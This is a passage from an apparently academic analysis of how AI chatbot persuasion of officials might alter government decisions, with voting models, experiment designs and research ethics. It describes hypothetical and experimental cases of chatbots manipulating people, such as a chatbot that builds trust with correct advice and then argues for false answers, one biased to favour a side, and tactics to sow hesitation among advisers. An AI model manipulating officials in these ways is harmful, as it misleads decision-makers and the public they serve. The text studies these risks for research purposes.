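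Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the legislator found the letter credible, because they assume a busy office won't answer a message that looks robotic. The assumption is reasonable, but an office that sends a standard reply to every letter would also answer AI-written and human-written letters equally often. An aide may have read the letter and written the reply without the legislator seeing it.

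Most importantly, a reply doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. A legislator can answer a letter on gun control politely and still vote as she had planned. The experiment also had no comparison group that received no letter, so it could not have measured an effect on votes or opinions. In terms of Zaller's model, the experiment concerns whether a message gets through to an office, not whether the legislator accepts it.

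AI-written letters that get through to legislators can still matter. Kreps told The Hill, in *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, that research has shown letters and emails influence the agenda. If legislators judge what voters care about partly from their mail, someone could mislead them with thousands of individually written letters, even if none contained a convincing argument. The legislators would be reasoning sensibly from false evidence about their own voters. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so mistakes like Rebecca Johnson's are a less reliable sign that a letter is AI-written than they were in 2020.

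None of the experiments on professionals, including this one, used a chatbot instructed to persuade, through conversation, a serving legislator, diplomat or senior officer to adopt a position.

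## From one official's changed mind to a government decision

A future experiment might find that such a chatbot moves officials 5 points towards a proposal. We would still not know how many government decisions it would change, because an official usually has to say yes or no and rarely decides alone.

### When a change of opinion changes a vote

Suppose each official votes for a proposal if her support is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A push of 5 points changes the votes of only those who started between 45 and 50. If officials' views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the share who switch depends on how popular the proposal already was:

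| Average support beforehand | Switch after a 5-point push | Switch after a 14-point push |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9% | 27% |
| 20 | 4% | 15% |

The number of switched votes also depends on how evenly the effect is spread. An unpopular proposal gains more votes if the chatbot moves a few officials a lot than if it moves all of them a little. Suppose it moves one official in ten by 50 points and the rest not at all, so the average shift is still 5 points. When average support is 20, about 8% of officials switch, twice as many as when everyone moves 5 points.

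Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of persuadees who at first opposed the assigned stance supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the bell-curve example with average support of 40, a 14-point push would win over 39% of opponents, which is roughly in line with these results.

An online participant who moves from 45 to 55 doesn't have to act on the change, but an official who would have to defend a reversal in public may act only when her support is well above 50. If officials average 40 and need to reach 70, a 5-point push switches 4% of them, compared with 9% if they only need to reach 50. For a small decision that is easy to undo, the threshold might be lower than 50.

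### From votes to a majority

Now suppose that five officials vote independently, each supports a measure with probability *p*, and three votes are enough to pass it. The chance that it passes is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

When *p* is 0.45, the measure passes 41% of the time. If a chatbot raises every member's probability to 0.50, the measure passes 50% of the time, so a 5-point increase for each member raises the chance of passage by 9 points.

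Persuading only one member has much less effect. Raising her probability of voting yes from 0.45 to 0.50 increases the measure's chance of passing by less than 2 points. Changing her vote from a certain no to a certain yes raises the chance of passing from 24% to 61%, because the other four members split evenly 37% of the time and her vote then decides the outcome.

The effect of persuasion depends heavily on the size of the voting body. In a legislature of 101 members who vote independently, raising each member's probability of supporting a bill from 0.45 to 0.50 increases its chance of passing from 16% to 50%, but any one member's vote is decisive only about 5% of the time. A chatbot that all the members use could therefore have a large effect on whether the bill passes, whereas someone who can reach only one person would do better to choose a member of a small committee.

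Members of real committees do not vote independently. They follow party instructions, trade votes and take cues from the chair. If four members usually vote with the chair, persuading the chair is almost the same as persuading the committee, while persuading any other member has little effect on the decision.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Groups can correct individual mistakes because their members make different ones. Suppose five officials each have a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly. They can consult a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

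| How the members decide | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 70% | 84% |
| Each follows the chatbot half the time | 75% | 83% |
| All follow the chatbot every time | 80% | 80% |

The chatbot makes each member more accurate but the committee slightly less accurate. When the chatbot is wrong, it misleads several members at once, leaving too few to outvote them. A study that tested officials one at a time would show the individual improvement but not the committee's loss of accuracy.

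The loss would be smaller if the members used different products or asked different questions, since their chatbots would make different mistakes. But someone who had instructed a chatbot to favour one side would want its errors to support that side for every member.

A shared adviser can also lead a group to overlook what only one member knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" experiments, the subject of *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008). All members receive some common information that favours the worse option, and each also has private facts that, combined with the others', favour the better one. Groups often choose the worse option because members don't share their private facts. If five officials read the same chatbot summary before a meeting about a failing hospital, its contents become common information. If only one of them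 has visited the hospital, the others would learn what she saw there only if she brought it up.

### Whether discussion removes a bias

Discussion might still expose a bad argument. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, using three large group experiments on biases that can make conflict more likely. The biases included the tendencies to think less of an offer because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation), to assume that an opponent acted on purpose, and to gamble when facing a loss.

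Groups were as biased as individuals. Whether a group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more prone to disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the result to the war in Ukraine. He said that an invasion that went worse than expected might make Vladimir Putin more willing to take risks, and that discussion with advisers was unlikely to reduce this.

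These experiments tested biases that people already had, not a view that a persuader had just given to one of them. If everyone in the room tends to gamble when losing, nobody is well placed to object. But if a chatbot has convinced only one member, the others still hold their original views and can argue with her, so a group may resist a single convert better than a shared bias. If the chatbot had persuaded everyone before the meeting, their new view would be more like a shared bias.

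In some groups, members have doubts but don't object. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe groupthink, in which a close-knit group of advisers wants agreement so much that it ignores a policy's limits and overestimates its chance of success. They contrast it with "polythink", in which members' views differ so widely that the group may do nothing. A persuader who wants to stop a decision could exploit polythink by giving each adviser a different reason to hesitate, without getting them to agree on a position.

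### Staff, rival advisers and clearance

Before most proposals reach a minister, an official drafts a paper, lawyers and the finance ministry comment on it, and departments that would lose money or authority object. The minister's private office then decides whether and when she sees it.

Political scientists say that where advisers stand depends on where they sit, meaning that advisers tend to recommend what suits their own institution. This tendency is usually criticised, but it may offer some protection against a one-sided chatbot. If a chatbot persuades a defence minister to move money from the army to the navy, the army's generals have a strong reason to look for errors in the chatbot's argument.

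A rival can also attack the source's credibility. An adviser who told a minister, truthfully or not, that her chatbot favoured the opposition might weaken its influence, as similar warnings did in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison.

Clearance works best when people check a paper independently. Suppose four offices each have a 30% chance of catching an error. If they check independently, the error gets past all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If all four instead ask the same chatbot to check the paper, and it has the same 30% chance of catching the error, the error gets through 70% of the time, even though the paper still carries four approvals.

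A leader who has advisers may still not hear objections. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014), a study of US federal executives just below cabinet level, describes research suggesting that advisers can make up for one person's limitations if the executive uses them properly. Groupthink can keep advisers from doing this. The psychologist Irving Janis recommended "vigilant problem-solving" instead, in which a group compares several options and looks for weaknesses in the one it prefers.

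Staff may also be the easiest people to influence. An aide who drafts briefings all day has more occasion to use a chatbot than the minister does, and usually has no public position to defend. She may know the subject better, though, which could make her harder to mislead. If a chatbot convinces her that one of four options is impractical and she leaves it out of a briefing, the minister chooses among the other three. That could change the minister's decision without changing the minister's opinion of the missing option, so an attitude scale would not capture the aide's influence.

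This can happen without anyone targeting the aide. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when nobody had told the model to persuade them. The direction and size of the shift depended on the stance the model took. An aide who uses a chatbot to understand an issue may take on some of its slant and pass it to the minister in a briefing paper that nobody thinks of as AI persuasion.

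### Leaders' experience

How well a leader can check advice depends partly on what she already knows. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) examines decisions in war using a principal-agent framework, which economists developed for cases where one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may know more or want something different. Here the leader is the principal, her advisers are the agents, and their relative experience can vary. Saunders's main idea is that experienced advisers can't fully replace experience in the leader.

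An experienced leader knows which questions to ask, can tell when an answer is evasive, and may remember the last time an agency promised a quick victory. A newcomer has to take more on trust, even with able advisers. The two American wars against Iraq offer a rough comparison, though they differed in too many other ways, including what provoked them, to isolate the effect of the president's experience. Dick Cheney and Colin Powell held senior posts during both wars. In 1991 they advised George H. W. Bush, who had directed the CIA and served eight years as vice president, and in 2003 they advised his son, whose main experience was as governor of Texas.

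A chatbot could help an inexperienced leader by suggesting questions for her generals. But she might be unable to judge either the chatbot's advice or the generals', and she may prefer the chatbot because it is available at any hour and doesn't belong to a rival agency. Experience isn't a complete safeguard. Saunders notes that it can have negative psychological effects as well as positive ones, and the officials in Friedman's surveys were overconfident despite their experience.

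### Adding up repeated conversations

An official can talk to a chatbot every working day, and each conversation might renew the effect of the last one as it fades. If these effects simply added up, the total would be alarming.

In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 14% of its size after a median of ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, about 82% would be left after each month, because 0.8215 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.14. Suppose an official has a new conversation every month, and each adds 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier ones. Her total shift then approaches:

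$$12.9 \times (1 + 0.8215 + 0.8215^2 + \dots) = \frac{12.9}{1 - 0.8215} \approx 72 \text{ points}$$

This is impossible for most people, since someone who starts at 50 can move only 50 points. The steady fade is also doubtful, because in *Levers* Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, far less than 82%. But if 60% of the effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet the later study found 1.9 points. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

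The total changes greatly with the assumption:

| Assumption | Shift after 12 monthly conversations | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fade, 14% left after ten months | 65.4 points | 72.3 points |
| Steady fade, 40% left after one month | 21.5 points | 21.5 points |
| 14% never fades, the rest is gone within a month | 32.8 points | no limit |
| Each conversation only restores the first effect | 12.9 points | 12.9 points |

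Existing data can't show which row is closest to the truth. Later conversations may add less because the official has heard the arguments before. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) similarly found that people changed their stance less often as a long chat went on, and mostly kept it after about 20 turns. But those turns came in quick succession, and a month's break between conversations might give the chatbot new events to discuss.

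Several conversations could also change an official's mind by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially if she has committed herself in public between them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effect.

### Studies that followed people for longer

In a few studies, people talked to the same chatbot repeatedly, but none of these studies appears to have measured whether persuasion on a policy accumulates over months. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Long-term Measurements*, that research on manipulation has concentrated on single sessions. Persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. The trials they describe last three to twelve weeks and mostly concern loneliness, companionship and emotional dependence.

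Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant data in *Talk2AI*. They published the conversations of 770 Italian adults who discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic and model, and reported after every session how much it had changed their opinion. Other researchers could use the data to see whether the reported changes grew or shrank from week to week.

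The data would still be a weak test of persuasion. The chatbots were instructed to point out fallacies and stay on the subject, but they weren't instructed to win people over to a chosen position, and there was no comparison group without chatbots. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 finished and passed the quality checks, and those who disliked arguing with a chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

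*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined more frequent contact. The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about UK policy debates and others about personal matters. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, while participants' sadness at ending conversations rose by about 2 points a week, mainly because of the final week.

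The appeal of a friendly chatbot may therefore fade while people's desire to keep using it grows. This matters for an official because a chatbot can renew a fading persuasive effect only if she returns to it. But people who discussed policy relied on the AI 8.6 points less than those who discussed personal matters, and neither attachment nor reliance measures change in policy views.

The best evidence on trust comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable chatbot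 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In government, such evidence rarely comes quickly. A minister may not know for years whether a chatbot's advice on pensions was sound, and by then a recession or a change of policy may have obscured the result. Jones and colleagues make the same point about political questions that nobody ever decisively settles.

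Their first experiment also shows how a persuader could exploit a record of correct advice. After advising participants correctly four times, the chatbot sometimes argued for a false answer to the fifth question, and it persuaded them in 96% of those cases. A chatbot that had been right only half the time persuaded them in 71%. These percentages are based on only 24 and 21 cases, the participants were psychology students, and they had been unsure about the fifth question. A minister with a settled view would presumably be harder to mislead, but she is also less likely to ask a chatbot.

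### Whether institutions absorb the influence

A chatbot's influence on one official is least likely to affect a government decision when the decision is slow and needs the agreement of many people with opposing interests. By the time a bill passes, most of the effect of one conversation may have faded. Organisational inertia can also stop a proposal, whether the advice behind it was good or bad. It kept American cities from adopting most of what they had tested.

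A chatbot that a minister trusts and consults every morning may avoid many of these checks, because she may form her view before her staff can comment. If she then presents the idea as her own, they have to contradict her rather than a chatbot, and some will be reluctant to. She may even use the chatbot to answer their objections, so that its arguments enter the discussion without anyone else knowing where they came from.

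The risk is therefore greatest when one person can act quickly and with few others involved, such as by ordering a military response, dismissing an official or making a promise to a foreign leader. Openness can restore some of the checks. When President Lee published Gemini's answers, his opponents could test them with their own questions.

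## How to design a persuasion experiment with policymakers

A direct test would compare how serving policymakers and the public respond to a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The software already exists, but senior policymakers are few and busy, so most design choices involve a trade-off between realism and the number of people who will take part.

### Choosing participants

Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, accept that presidents and prime ministers are often out of reach. They suggest cabinet members, diplomats, presidential advisers and senior military officers as proxies. Researchers can also recruit people further from the top, at some cost in realism:

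| Group | What they share with senior policymakers | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officials below the top | Experience and current pressures | Full responsibility for the largest decisions |
| Former officials | Experience | Current pressures, up-to-date information |
| Staff | Daily work on real decisions | The final say, usually a public position |
| War-college students | Some years of command or policy work | Decisions that take effect while they study |
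| Candidates for office | Party loyalty and public positions | Often, experience of governing |

War colleges and civil-service schools are probably the best compromise for recruiting participants. Friedman's surveys at defence colleges mostly had very high response rates, and students can spare an hour more easily than ministers can. Former officials are good for piloting the materials, because using serving officials in a pilot leaves fewer for the experiment.

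Researchers could help isolate the effect of holding office by testing several hundred candidates before an election and again a year later. Narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike on average, except that the winners now hold office. This comparison needs many close races, so local elections are the practical setting, but becoming a councillor may not change people the way becoming a minister does.

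Asking ordinary people to imagine that they are leaders is a poor substitute for testing real policymakers. Dietrich and colleagues cite a study by Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which imagining this made hawkish participants more hawkish and dovish ones more dovish. Researchers can instead place lay participants under one real condition that policymakers face, such as a deadline or a duty to justify their answers. This also calls for caution, because in the Danish experiments councillors and the public reacted differently to having to justify an answer.

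### Response rates and identity checks

Response rates range from a few percent, as in Bram's study, to 53% and 85% in two of Dietrich and colleagues' own survey experiments. The studies differ in both population and recruitment approach. Dietrich and colleagues recommend a short personal request that explains why the research matters to the official's work, up to three emails at three-day intervals, and then phone calls. They suggest offering a briefing on the results instead of payment, which anti-corruption rules prevent many officials from accepting. *Surveying individual political elites* (2018) adds that politicians dislike being treated as "just another number".

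Experiments with policymakers take time. One of the three researchers met 120 NATO officials over six months, and each official completed a five-minute experiment on paper before an interview. A persuasion experiment would need more time with each official, because a persuasive conversation takes longer than five minutes.

A low response rate is a problem if people who agree to take part are also easier to persuade. If a chatbot moves participants by 10 points but would not have moved the people who refused, the average effect on everyone invited would be 9 points with a 90% response rate and half a point with a 5% response rate. Researchers can't observe how the refusers would have responded, but they can compare participants who agreed at once with those who needed several reminders. If the reluctant participants are persuaded just as much, it is less likely that the refusers would have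 responded very differently.

An aide may answer in an official's place, and in a chat experiment the official's replies could come from another chatbot. In-person sessions avoid both problems. For online sessions, researchers can write to a verified personal address, begin with a short video call, disable pasting, and ask at the end who answered.

Officials may also want to check the researchers. Dietrich and colleagues have arrived at meetings where officials had printouts of the researcher's photograph and CV, and they say officials worry that a foreign government or someone else might be monitoring an online survey. A chatbot experiment is riskier than a questionnaire, because a transcript showing which arguments changed a general's mind would be valuable to an intelligence service. Researchers could reduce the risk by running the model on their own computers and storing transcripts without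 names. Anonymity can limit the analysis, though. Haley Swedlund had to promise aid officials that she wouldn't identify their agencies to get them to take part.

### Language models in place of officials

It would be much easier to have language models play the officials. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely models match experts in a wargame. The 214 participants, who had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia, formed 48 teams that advised a fictional US president on a crisis with China near Taiwan. In separate games, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams.

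The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts'. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no significant difference in how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the researchers would have missed some real differences.

The models were worst at responding differently when playing different people, which a persuasion study would need them to do. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their choices, even when the researchers described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when the instructions stressed that they must reach agreement through discussion. Such a model can't show whether a general and a diplomat would respond differently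 to the same argument.

These models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to produce better discussions. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a related weakness in a November 2025 wargame that also used an older model. ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Experts on Russia judged ChatGPT more measured and less volatile than the real Russian leadership, probably partly because its instructions penalised escalation.

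Even with better models, researchers would need results from real ministers to check that simulated ministers respond to persuasion in the same way, and those results are missing. Simulations are more useful for preparation, such as checking that the persuasive chatbot stays on topic and follows its instructions.

### Getting more from a small sample

Asking for a rating before the conversation makes the estimate much more precise, as the earlier power calculation showed. Some researchers avoid this because participants may stick to their first answer to look consistent. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs with and without repeated measurement in six studies and found large gains in precision with little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a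 partial replication with 13,163 US adults, also favors repeated measurement for most survey experiments.

A politician may feel more bound by her first answer than an ordinary adult would, because opponents often quote her past statements against her. Researchers could make the first ratings harder to remember by collecting them a week before the conversation, among questions on other subjects.

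Each official can also discuss several issues. Take again 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public, with prior ratings that correlate at 0.8 with later ones. If participants discuss more than one issue, they talk to a persuasive chatbot about half of them and a neutral one about the rest. The smallest gap between officials and the public that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is then:

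| Issues per person | If everyone is equally persuadable | If persuadability varies (standard deviation 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 points | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 6.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 4.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 4.1 points |

Researchers can learn more about each participant by adding issues, but this won't tell them about officials who did not take part. Even with an unlimited number of issues, the smallest detectable gap in the last column would be about 2.9 points. Participants would also tire, and by the fifth conversation an official may discount the chatbot after noticing that it keeps taking sides. Researchers can check for these effects by randomizing the order of the issues.

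Recruiting 100 officials in each of five countries would address the shortage of participants, if every team followed the same procedure. The average across countries would be more precise, but 100 officials would still be too few to say much about any one country.

Researchers can also use a paired public sample to sharpen the estimate for officials. A multilevel model analyses both groups together and pulls the uncertain estimate for officials towards the public's. The size of the pull depends on how much the model expects the two groups to differ. Suppose a chatbot moves the public by 12 points, which we treat as exact, and moves a small sample of officials by 4 points with a standard error of 3:

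| Expected difference between groups (standard deviation) | Weight on the officials' own data | Combined estimate for officials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 11.2 points |
| 3 points | 50% | 8.0 points |
| 10 points | 92% | 4.7 points |

The approach in the top row nearly assumes that the result transfers, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Researchers could base the expected difference on earlier paired experiments and fix it before they collect data. They should also report the estimate from the officials' data alone. They can more safely borrow other information from the public sample, such as which issues people change their minds about most easily.

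Researchers can run the same experiments on the public and on serving officials. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) did this with US citizens and State Department employees in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*. They used a conjoint design, which randomly varies several details of the cases that participants judge.

### One chat, a long-term adviser or a wargame

A single conversation of about ten minutes is the easiest treatment to arrange, and its results are the easiest to compare with those from lay participants. But it can't show how a chatbot influences officials who have come to trust it.

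To study trust, researchers could give officials an AI adviser for several weeks of ordinary work. It would answer neutrally on most topics and favour one side on a few chosen at random. Some officials would hardly use it, and others would also consult another chatbot. The analysis should still include everyone who received the adviser, because those who use it most may also be the easiest to persuade. Including everyone reduces the measured effect but better reflects what would happen if a government department adopted the tool.

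A wargame can put participants under some of the pressures of office. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, Chinese militia boats confront a US carrier group. Each team first recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. The weapon then misfires, causing Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomly varied whether China responds by escalating or by trying to preserve the status quo. China's response affected what the experts chose to do next, but the researchers did not detect an effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

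This experiment could be adapted to test persuasion. It did not do so itself, since no team had an AI adviser and the humans and models never played together. The game has no best answer, and the president's instructions to protect American lives and to avoid escalation conflict, so a chatbot could argue to some teams for firing and to others for restraint. A team's first choices don't alter the second part of the scenario, so every team given the same version faces the same situation.

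The disadvantage is that researchers would have 48 teams to compare rather than 214 individuals. Suppose half the teams received a persuasive adviser, and about half of all teams would have chosen a given action without its influence. The adviser would have to change the share of teams choosing that action by about 40 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Asking players for a private recommendation before the team discussion would provide more data. Researchers could also give the adviser to only one member of each team, to see whether that member persuades the others.

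Wolfe's game shows that senior officers will join a game with an AI player and take its moves seriously. When the AI invented a legal basis for Russia's presence in the disputed waters, the NATO players debated how to answer it. But the game can't show how much the AI changed their decisions, because the AI was their opponent and no comparison team faced a human playing Russia.

### Which advisers to compare

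A useful experiment would compare an AI that argues for a proposal, an AI that argues against it, a neutral AI that presents both sides, and a human adviser.

If officials favour the proposal more after talking to the AI that argues for it than after talking to the one that argues against it, the side the AI argued has influenced them. The neutral AI shows where their views would have ended up after a balanced account of the same evidence. If officials move 8 points after the one-sided case and 7 after the balanced one, they have mostly responded to information they lacked.

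Comparing the AI with a human adviser shows whether officials respond to AI in particular or to any well-prepared argument. For a fair comparison, the human should argue for one side, work from the same evidence as the AI and write in the same chat window. An in-person conversation would be closer to how ministers usually take advice, but it would change several things at once.

### What to measure

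Attitude ratings are quick and allow direct comparison with earlier experiments. They don't show whether an official was right to change her mind.

Forecasts can help test whether a chatbot makes officials more accurate. Suppose it raises an official's estimate of the chance that a ceasefire will last three months from 40% to 60%. Under the scoring rule Friedman used, her score improves from 0.36 to 0.16 if the ceasefire lasts and worsens from 0.16 to 0.36 if it doesn't. A single forecast could score well or badly by luck, so researchers would need to compare scores over many questions. Forecasts work only for questions that will soon have a clear answer, which excludes many of the most important policies.

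A draft memo is closer to an official's real work. After the conversation, she writes a page of advice to a minister. Readers then record its options, objections and claims without knowing which adviser she had. This could detect an aide dropping an option, but a memo may take half an hour to write, and readers may disagree about how to classify it.

Simulated choices, such as dividing a budget or ordering a blockade in a wargame, force officials to give something up. The stakes are still imaginary unless researchers add real money, as Vivalt and Coville did.

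### A worked design

Suppose 200 officials on courses at four staff colleges and civil-service schools take part in person, along with 1,000 members of the public of similar age and education. Before the conversations, everyone rates ten technical proposals from 0 to 100. One proposal is that hospitals should store enough fuel to run for 72 hours without mains power. Each proposal has honest arguments on both sides, but none has a clear party line, so the results would be weak evidence about politically contested issues.

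A computer randomly assigns each person's ten issues as follows:

| Number of issues | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | AI argues for the proposal |
| 2 | AI argues against it |
| 1 | Neutral AI presents both sides |
| 1 | Human adviser argues for a randomly chosen side |
| 4 | No conversation |

Six conversations of eight minutes each take 48 minutes, which would fit into two class sessions. Participants then rate all ten proposals again. For each issue, they also forecast a figure that will be published within three months. The main measure is:

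$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average rating after AI argues for} - \text{average rating after AI argues against}}{2}$$

Dividing by two gives the average effect of one chatbot, as in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. The neutral conversations show whether the arguments for and against were equally effective.

After the second set of ratings, participants learn which side each adviser was told to support and receive a fact-checked summary of both cases. They then rate the proposals once more, which shows how much of the effect this correction removes. Three months later, they rate the proposals again and the researchers score the forecasts. This follow-up measures the effect that remains after the correction, so it can't show how quickly an uncorrected effect would fade. If only 140 officials reply, it might also miss a remaining effect as small as the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and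 colleagues found in lay participants.

Before comparing policymakers with the public, the researchers need to confirm that the chatbot clearly persuaded the public. Most of the treatments that Guntermann and Lenz reviewed had no clear effect on the public.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as transfer. The direction of the effect transfers if the whole 95% confidence interval for officials is above zero. Its size transfers if the whole interval for the difference between officials and the public is within 3 points of zero, where 3 points is a quarter of a 12-point effect. Neither transfers if the interval for officials starts at or below zero and ends below 3 points.

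The table applies these rules to invented results in which the chatbot moved the public by 12 points. It uses the earlier assumptions about prior ratings and varying persuadability.

| Effect on officials (95% interval) | Officials minus public (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 (9.8 to 13.2) | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.4) | Direction and size transfer |
| 9.5 (7.8 to 11.2) | −2.5 (−4.4 to −0.6) | Direction transfers, size uncertain |
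| 5.0 (3.3 to 6.7) | −7.0 (−8.9 to −5.1) | Only direction transfers |
| 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | −11.5 (−13.4 to −9.6) | Neither transfers |

The hardest thing to establish is that the size of the effect carries over from the public to officials. Even if both groups responded identically, this experiment would meet the standard only about three times in four. The intervals also apply only to these ten issues, and a different ten might produce a different gap.

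## The ethics of experiments that try to influence people in power

The 200 officials in that design could consent to a chatbot arguing with them, but not on behalf of the people they govern. Changing a Prolific participant's mind may change one vote among millions, while changing a minister's mind may affect people who have never heard of the study. In a mild case of this, Brazilian mayors adopted tax reminders after attending the researchers' session on them, and residents received letters because of an experiment they had not joined. The harm was probably small, since the evidence was real and the letters asked people to pay what they already owed.

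Officials' working time also belongs to the public, and a hospital regulator who takes part in an experiment has less time to regulate hospitals. Officials are easy to identify too. The 1,894 people in Friedman's surveys came from more than 40 countries, an average of fewer than 50 per country. Someone who knew a participant's country, rank and branch of service might be able to name him.

On the other hand, officials have weaker grounds than private people for refusing scrutiny, because the public is entitled to know how they use their power. That is a good argument for studying what officials do, but a weaker one for trying to change it.

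### What the political science principles allow

The main guidance for political scientists is *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which the American Political Science Association adopted in April 2020. Its twelve principles are not binding, but researchers who depart from them should have good reason and explain it when they publish. Journal editors have begun to press authors on this, including any deception and likely effects on politics, according to *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants*.

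Four of the principles matter most for experiments that try to persuade officials:

| Principle | What researchers should normally do | Exception for powerful people |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask the people they deal with directly, especially if those people might refuse | Researchers may sometimes go without consent |
| Deception | Consider whether it is necessary and whether they can debrief people afterwards | The balance of power between researcher and subject counts |
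| Power | Take special care with vulnerable people | Covert or deceptive research may sometimes be permissible even if it risks more than minimal harm |
| Impact | Avoid compromising political processes without the consent of those directly involved | Researchers may sometimes go without consent |

APSA bases the exception on accountability. Officials answer to the public for how they do their jobs, so some damage to their reputation or employability may be acceptable. The case is stronger for officials with more responsibility for policy, so it is stronger for a school superintendent than for a teacher. The exception doesn't cover officials' private lives or other kinds of harm.

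This reasoning suits research that exposes officials' conduct. A legislator who ignores letters from ethnic minorities has little reason to complain if a study reveals it. But if a chatbot persuades her to oppose a flood barrier, the people who suffer are those living by the river, who have done nothing wrong. An official's power weakens her own claim to protection, but it also increases the harm that an experiment on her could do to others.

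APSA says that the impact principle doesn't apply when someone volunteers for a laboratory experiment, changes her opinion and later votes differently in an election. That exemption is reasonable for one voter but less convincing for a minister who takes her new opinion into a cabinet meeting, even if she consented just as freely.

A participant's consent may be less free than it looks. War colleges are good places to recruit, but if the commandant introduces the researcher, a colonel may worry that refusing would look bad. Researchers could let officers decline privately and give them something else to do for the hour. More officers would probably decline, and the results would be less representative of officers in general.

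### The American exemption and the Canadian policy

American researchers must also follow federal regulations known as the Common Rule if the government funds their work or their university applies the rule to all research on people. A committee called an institutional review board checks each project unless it is exempt.

A regulation from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 1991) used to exempt surveys, interviews, tests and observation of public behaviour from board review if the subjects were elected or appointed officials or candidates for office. The exemption applied even when researchers recorded the subjects' names and the answers could damage their careers. Studies of most other people required review under those conditions.

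The exemption did not mention interventions, meaning things researchers do to change how people think or behave. HHS later explained that it had read a neighbouring exemption, for surveys of people in general, as excluding interventions. A researcher could therefore have asked a senator about a missile treaty without review, but would probably have needed review to test whether a chatbot could change her mind about it.

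HHS deleted the officials' exemption in a revision that took full effect in January 2019. Almost all of the about 100 public comments on the deletion opposed it. Critics said it would discourage research on politics, expose researchers to lawsuits and make officials harder to hold to account. HHS replied that another exemption would still cover nearly all surveys of officials, and that work meant to expose particular officials, as journalism does, doesn't count as research under the rule. APSA, which had opposed the change, says the regulations now give boards no basis for allowing harm to an official's reputation or employability.

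For persuasion experiments, the deletion probably matters less than a new exemption in the same revision. The exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend participants, embarrass them or have a lasting bad effect on them. Researchers must also either record answers anonymously, collect only answers that would do no damage if disclosed, or have a board check their privacy measures. They can hide the study's purpose only if participants agreed beforehand to be misled about it.

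A short conversation with a persuasive chatbot might qualify. But these conditions concern only the person taking part, so an experiment could meet all of them and still contribute to a bad defence contract.

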